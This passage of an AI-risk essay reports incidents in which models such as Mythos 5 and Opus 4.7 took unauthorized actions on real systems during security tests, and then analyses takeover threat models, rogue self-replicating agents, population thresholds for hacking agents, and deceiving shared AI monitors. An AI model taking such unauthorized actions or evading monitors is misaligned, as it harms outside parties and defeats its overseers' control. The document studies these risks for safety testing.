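The models could recognize most of this evidence but usually didn't during the task. The two rows aren't fully comparable because the research model's figures cover only a period when it was debating whether the internet was real.

Investigators also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, they gave it stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. Telling it outright that the system was live stopped that plan, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

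Reminders of the rules quickly became less effective. When investigators reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew the company was real but assumed it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. But a notice forbidding access cut its rate of engaging with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit instruction from the operator stopped the engagement completely.

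The research model eventually recognized a real company and stopped, but only 5.5% of replays from that point ended the same way. When the model had an approved way to give up after its original target disappeared, it always did so within four steps. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so was broken.

As in CoinRun, two different goals can require the same actions until the environment changes. "Find the information" and "find the information without harming outsiders" differ in practice only if the exercise leaks, because a properly sealed exercise has no outsiders. Mythos 5 fits this pattern best, since changing what it said about its surroundings had little effect on its actions. Opus 4.7 looks more like a careless agent with a false belief about permission. Unlike the CoinRun agent, all the models were still pursuing their assigned task,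 and Anthropic found no other goals and no attempts by the models to hide their actions.

What Mythos 5 believed is also uncertain. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text picked up signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, but their output is sometimes made up.

Anthropic found no single cause in the training. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. That would make the assumption a shortcut, like relying on the ink marks in the skin-cancer images. Anthropic had also left out of Mythos 5's final training some exercises that set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting that it is impossible. It left them out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. On a ten-point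 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with a larger set of such exercises averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

This kind of behaviour did not depend on the leak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. A later search of about 481 million of Anthropic's own transcripts found no further incidents as serious as the four. This does not establish a rate for such behaviour, because nobody knows how many of those runs offered a similar opportunity.

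Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their figures may not predict what they would do to real systems. The improvement was also uneven. When investigators replayed the research model's decision to attack neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never refrained.

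Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in these comparisons, so greater ability did not bring worse behaviour here. This is evidence against the idea that an agent's aims must get worse as its abilities grow, but little evidence against Soares, who expected such measures to improve until systems became far more capable.

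## What follows for scenarios in which AI causes serious harm?

An agent with an unintended aim can do harm only if it is competent enough to pursue that aim. Losing its abilities outside its home environment could therefore make such an agent fairly safe, depending on the *threat model*, a specific, step-by-step account of how a system could cause harm. Threat models differ in how many unfamiliar fields the system must master, how long it must keep going, whether opponents respond, and whether people supply what it lacks.

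| Threat model | Unfamiliar fields | Time needed | Do opponents respond? | Do people fill the gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One severe accident | None or one | Minutes to days | No | They have already given the system its access |
| Misuse by people | Few, and the user can choose them | Hours to months | Yes, once they notice | Yes, deliberately |
| Takeover by an AI | Many | Probably months or years | Yes, with everything they have | Only if the AI persuades, pays or deceives them |
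| Persistence without human upkeep | Nearly all, including manufacturing | Indefinitely | Perhaps not | No |

### Accidents and misuse

In accidents, brittleness often causes the harm. An AI that balances a power grid can cause a blackout even if it has no ability outside its home environment. It only has to respond badly to a combination of faults that its training did not cover, while its operators trust it enough to leave it in charge. If such systems make 100 million decisions a year and one in ten million goes disastrously wrong, they will cause about ten disasters a year.

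Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 10,000 copies each fail on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and the rest can probably cover their work. If they all fail on the same day because they share a flaw, all 10,000 stop working about once every three years.

The risk of misuse depends much less on brittleness, because a person can give the AI the tasks it does well and do the rest. Imagine a ten-step crime in which an AI has a 95% chance of completing each of seven steps but only a 20% chance of completing each of the other three. Working alone, it succeeds 0.95⁷ × 0.2³ of the time, or about 0.6%. If a human accomplice takes over the three hard steps and has a 90% chance of completing each, the figure rises to 51%, even though the AI is just as brittle as before. The AI's weaknesses still protect people if it lacks a skill that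 few criminals have either, such as difficult laboratory work.

### Would a takeover expose an AI's gaps?

To take over the world, an AI would have to do something nobody has ever done, against people who would go to extreme lengths to stop it. Some sceptics therefore distinguish whether an AI would want to take over from whether it could, and they expect almost every general AI to lack the ability. An AI with the motive but not the ability might try anyway and fail, which would warn people while they could still act.

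The sceptics expect failure because of brittleness. All people have mental flaws and all complex programs have bugs, so advanced AI will probably have some too. Training removes the flaws that hurt performance on the tasks it covers but leaves many others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in conspiracies, and this did not weaken his chess. An AI could likewise be a brilliant engineer and hold some delusion that would only matter in a war. It could look for its own errors, but it would have to use the same flawed judgement, so a system that is certain the Earth is flat may respond to contrary evidence by inventing a bigger conspiracy.

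One reply is that a takeover would be more familiar to an AI than it sounds. Developers may well train AI in strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity, engineering, research and running large organizations, because these skills are useful in business. An AI that can manage a multinational company already has many of the skills it would need to gain power over people. If so, much of a takeover would fall within the AI's home environment, even if nobody ever trained it to carry one out.

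Sceptics answer that the AI's opponents would include the best at each of these, so the AI would need to be close to the best at all of them. No human is that good at all of them. A champion triathlete would lose a relay to a team of a champion swimmer, a champion cyclist and a champion runner. But the AI side could also be a team. Developers already run thousands of copies of a model at once, and each copy could specialize. General models also tend to improve at many tasks together, whereas an adult usually improves at only a few each year.

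The comparison with human specialists is therefore weak, but the sceptics are right that relative ability matters. An AI far more capable than any person might still lose if many equally capable systems tried to stop it. That protection requires defending systems that are reliable and do not share the attacker's aims or flaws.

A second sceptical argument is that even superintelligent systems, which would be far better than people at nearly everything, would still make mistakes with serious consequences, because some problems require information or computing power that intelligence cannot replace. Nobody could work out from a few video frames of a falling apple that all masses attract one another, because the footage does not contain the evidence. An exact calculation of how a handful of atoms behave can need more bits of memory than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists use approximations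 instead, and must run experiments to find out whether they are good enough. An AI trying to build a new weapon might also have to run experiments, which would take time and could attract attention.

Brittleness is a good reason to doubt any plan that has to work the first time. It is weaker evidence against AI takeover in general, since human conquerors have made serious mistakes and won anyway, and the defenders would make mistakes too. How much an error sets the AI back depends largely on whether it can correct the error before anyone responds.

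Failed attempts might also make later ones harder, by prompting governments to increase monitoring and pay for more safety research. An AI that expected a more powerful rival to appear soon might rebel while its chances were still poor. However, developers would probably keep building more capable systems after a failure unless someone stopped them, so early warnings would help only if defences improved faster than the systems did.

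### Many steps and many attempts

A plan with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If each step has a 70% chance, the plan works about 3% of the time. A moderate loss of ability outside an agent's home environment can therefore ruin a long plan. Modest improvements are dangerous for the same reason, since raising the success rate of each step from 70% to 90% makes the whole plan 12 times as likely to work.

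These figures assume that a single failure ends the plan. Often an agent can try again, unless the failure alerts someone who stops it. If each try succeeds with probability *s*, and each failed try ends the plan with probability *c*, the agent eventually completes the step with probability

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*).

The table shows the results when *s* is 70%.

| Chance that a failed try ends the plan | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all ten |
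|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 3% |
| 50% | 82% | 14% |
| 20% | 92% | 44% |
| 5% | 98% | 81% |

The agent is equally likely to make errors in every row. Its chance of success depends on how often its opponents notice an error and act on it, so a brittle agent can do better against careless opponents than a reliable agent can against alert ones.

Repeating a whole plan can also make up for a low success rate. If 200 independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Similarly, people have spread many harmful species around the world even though most introductions do little harm.

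Attempts by copies of the same model are not independent, though, because the copies share flaws. This makes it less likely that any attempt will succeed, but if one does, many others probably will too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model has a flaw that dooms every attempt, and that without the flaw each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Each attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but 200 attempts produce at least one success only about 10% of the time, compared with 87% if they were independent. The average number of successes is two in both cases, because about 20 of the 200 attempts succeed when the flaw is absent.

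Within a single plan, shared causes of failure have the opposite effect. If 90% of models can complete all ten steps and the rest can complete none, each step has an average success rate of 90%. The plan also works 90% of the time, compared with 35% if the steps failed independently. Multiplying the steps' average success rates can therefore make a capable system look much less dangerous than it is.

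Defenders share flaws too. If a thousand companies rely on the same AI monitor, an attacker who learns to deceive it may be able to get past it at every company.

### Breeding and escape

To keep running without any human upkeep, an AI would have to generate electricity, replace worn-out chips and maintain the factories that make them. Language models controlling a simulated robot still rarely manage to put a dish in a dishwasher, so a system that got rid of its human caretakers today would soon stop working.

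In the loose sense, the AI runs without anyone's permission on computers that people maintain, much as feral pigeons live in cities. This requires far fewer abilities, and it was the subject of a dispute in the journal *PNAS* in 2026. That April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published a warning there about *evolvable AI*, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their *breeder* scenario, people set the standards for success and control which systems reproduce. In their *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control, and whatever copies itself best becomes more common.

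*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarizes an argument that AI could become dangerous long before it surpasses human intelligence. It gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. And since AI and people depend on some of the same resources, a system that copied itself efficiently enough would eventually take resources that people need.

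Müller and his co-authors also argue that imperfect control undermines itself by favouring whatever can escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose defenders delete 99.9% of a million rogue copies. If the 1,000 survivors hid better and pass that ability on, their descendants will hide better too, and the same clean-up will remove far fewer. But if the survivors were just lucky, the next clean-up will work as well as the first.

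The argument therefore depends on copies differing in ways that their descendants inherit. These differences are unlikely to come from random copying errors, and more plausibly come from agents rewriting their own instructions, tools or stored memories.

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, had already examined a similar argument from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks claimed that competition between AI developers would favour selfish systems because it meets the minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants multiply more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich answer that dog breeding meets the same conditions and has often produced obedience, because the breeders wanted it.

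Boudry and Friederich define an organism as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and as feral once it escapes that control. By this definition, today's AI systems are domesticated, but they may still be dangerous. An army could select AI for its skill at killing, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI would be a grave danger if it went feral and competed without human supervision.

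Boudry answered the April paper in *PNAS* in July and argued his case at greater length online. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that AI is still domesticated and not close to becoming feral. Müller and his co-authors had described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that produce modified versions of themselves, as a step toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests used to score the agents, and that those scores largely determine which agents have successors. He also denies that the spread of freely downloadable models amounts to blind evolution. He compares the thousands of users who modify a model for their own purposes to the many farmers who bred local varieties of crops without any central plan.

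Boudry is less convincing about whether breeding AI for intelligence weakens human control. The April paper contrasts AI with livestock, which farmers bred for traits such as milk or fur that did not help the animals escape. He replies that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so playing better gives it no way to resist its owners. An agent that can write software and use the internet has many more options.

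Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they want regulation before scientists are certain of the danger.

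In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that too much caution also does harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. He accepts that AI developers may not understand the inner workings of the systems they select, but points out that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing genetics. However, dog breeders could tolerate rare failures because a vicious dog could not copy itself around the world overnight. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves.

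### What AI wants and whether it survives

Some claims in this dispute are about an AI's motives, while others are about whether it could survive and spread. Settling one kind often doesn't settle the other.

| Claim | Concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting AI for intelligence will make it seek to escape control | Motives | Disputed |
| When current models deceive people, they serve interests of their own | Motives | Disputed |
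| AI systems can copy themselves to other computers | Survival | Shown in experiments |
| Imperfect removal favours copies that are harder to remove | Survival | Both sides accept it for AI that evolves in the wild |
| Feral AI would cause a catastrophe rather than a lasting stalemate | Survival | Disputed |

Boudry's main argument about motives is that language models only appear to deceive. A model imitates deceptive people in its training text but gains nothing from deceiving anyone, whereas an animal's genes become more common when its deception works. Boudry may be right about what deception is, but his argument offers little reassurance about harm, because a false message can mislead an operator whether or not its sender has any interests. Boudry himself says that a virus can wreak havoc without wanting to.

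Brittleness matters most to the claims about survival. An AI that escaped tomorrow would come from a domesticated line and might cope badly with computers whose owners were trying to remove it. But domesticated rabbits, pigs and rice have established feral populations, although nobody knows how many other escapes failed. Evolution would improve a feral AI only if some copies survived long enough to pass on their differences.

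Boudry expects feral AI and its opponents to reach a stalemate. He compares feral AI to computer viruses, which have persisted for decades despite antivirus software but have not caused a global catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But in their earlier paper, he and Friederich observed that most computer viruses multiply without varying, which makes them only a marginal case of natural selection. The history of computer viruses is therefore weak evidence about systems that could adapt.

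The comparison with parasites is strongest while AI needs people to maintain its computers, because a strain that destroyed its hosts would also destroy itself. But natural selection has no foresight, so such a strain could still arise, and there is only one human civilization for it to destroy. If robots ever maintained the computers, even this restraint would disappear. Boudry acknowledges one exception to his rule about stalemates: humans wiped out several large animals in prehistoric times. He thinks the comparison fails because feral AI would face capable, domesticated AI rather than large and less intelligent animals. His case for a stalemate therefore depends on defenders having reliable AI of their own.

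### When a population of agents can grow

Ecologists have tools for studying survival and growth without reference to motives. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such tools to assess AI, and derives three risk indicators from ecological models of populations and ecosystems. In a population model, a population grows when additions outpace losses, regardless of how impressive its members are.

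Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this idea to agents that break into computers to run more agents. In each period, every agent makes an attempt that succeeds with probability *q* and adds κ new agents on average when it does. Defenders, expired passwords and exhausted budgets remove a share μ of the existing agents. A population of *N* agents then changes by

*N*(κ*q* − μ)

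in each period. It grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ, and its size makes no difference. If μ/κ is 20%, agents that succeed 10% of the time die out whether there are ten of them or ten thousand.

Collaboration changes this result. When all *N* agents work on a shared attempt, they can divide the search for a weakness and pool what they find. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the probability that the joint attempt succeeds is

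*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β),

where *p*₀ is the success rate that testers measured with *N*₀ agents, and β reflects how much larger groups benefit. In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and β is 0.035, so doubling the population reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. Even this small benefit is enough to create a threshold. If the agents need a 20% success rate to replace their losses, a population of fewer than about 463 shrinks and a larger one grows. Ecologists call this a *strong Allee effect*, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

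The threshold is very sensitive to the numbers. The second and third rows below each change one assumption in the example.

| Version of the example | Population needed for growth |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 463 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time, not 10% | 90 |
| Defenders remove agents half as fast again | About 21,000 |

A moderate improvement in the agents' skill reduces the threshold by four-fifths, while a moderate improvement in defence raises it 45-fold. A population that seems too weak to survive may therefore be able to grow after one model update, and better monitoring may reverse the change.

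Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model and do not claim that any real population is near such a threshold. They assume that the rate of losses stays the same as the population grows, although a larger group would probably be easier to detect. They also assume that the agents never run short of computers to take over. But real agents have already collaborated in this way. Those that attacked the company Hugging Face used their own message board to share weaknesses they had found. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

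METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* evaluated agents used inside four leading AI companies. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal unauthorized deployment, but not the ability to sustain it against serious countermeasures.

### What to test

If the main danger comes from fragile systems in important jobs, testers should look for the conditions in which those systems fail. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, they need about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure, and for one in a million they need about three million. Those cases must also resemble the ones the system will meet, which is hard to arrange for conditions nobody has anticipated. Limiting what any one system controls and keeping a different kind of system as a backup can reduce the damage from failures the tests miss.

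An AI system's average score across many tasks is a poor measure of its potential for misuse, because a criminal may need only the one skill at which the system excels. Testers learn more by measuring how much more people can accomplish with the system than without it.

If dangerous systems are robustly capable, laboratory tests of ability are a better guide to what they could do elsewhere. Robust capability does not make good behaviour in those tests more reassuring, because a system can keep its skills in new conditions while pursuing the wrong aim, as the accidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026 suggest. Testers therefore need situations in which a system pursuing the intended aim would act differently from one pursuing a likely substitute. They also need to test the system against defenders who respond, because an agent's chance of completing a long plan depends heavily on what happens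 after its first error.

To assess persistence, testers have to study populations as well as single agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment, measuring how their success at hacking changes, and repeating this for each new generation of models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking five properties:

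- whether a system can start new copies of itself
- whether its instructions, memories or tools persist from one version to the next
- whether it can modify them
- whether some versions are more likely to survive or spread
- whether it has access to resources such as cloud computers

A system with all five properties could evolve even if each copy were fairly incompetent. Rana and Singh would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require tests of whether agents still shut down when conditions change.

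When an AI fails a test of dangerous ability, the result is reassuring only until the failure is fixed. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make their systems work in more conditions, so they try to remove this kind of fragility. Sometimes new software around an existing model is enough, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol on unfamiliar puzzle games. Testers should therefore also measure how much training, software or human help it takes to overcome a failure. If a small team can do it in a week, the failure offers little protection against a determined user, or against an AI that can do the same work itself.

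Some weaknesses last, as KataGo's blind spot did. But people who wanted to rely on such a weakness in a dangerous system would have to find it in advance, probably by practising on a copy. They would also have to hope that the system did not learn from its first defeat and that, unlike KataGo, it had no one to retrain it.
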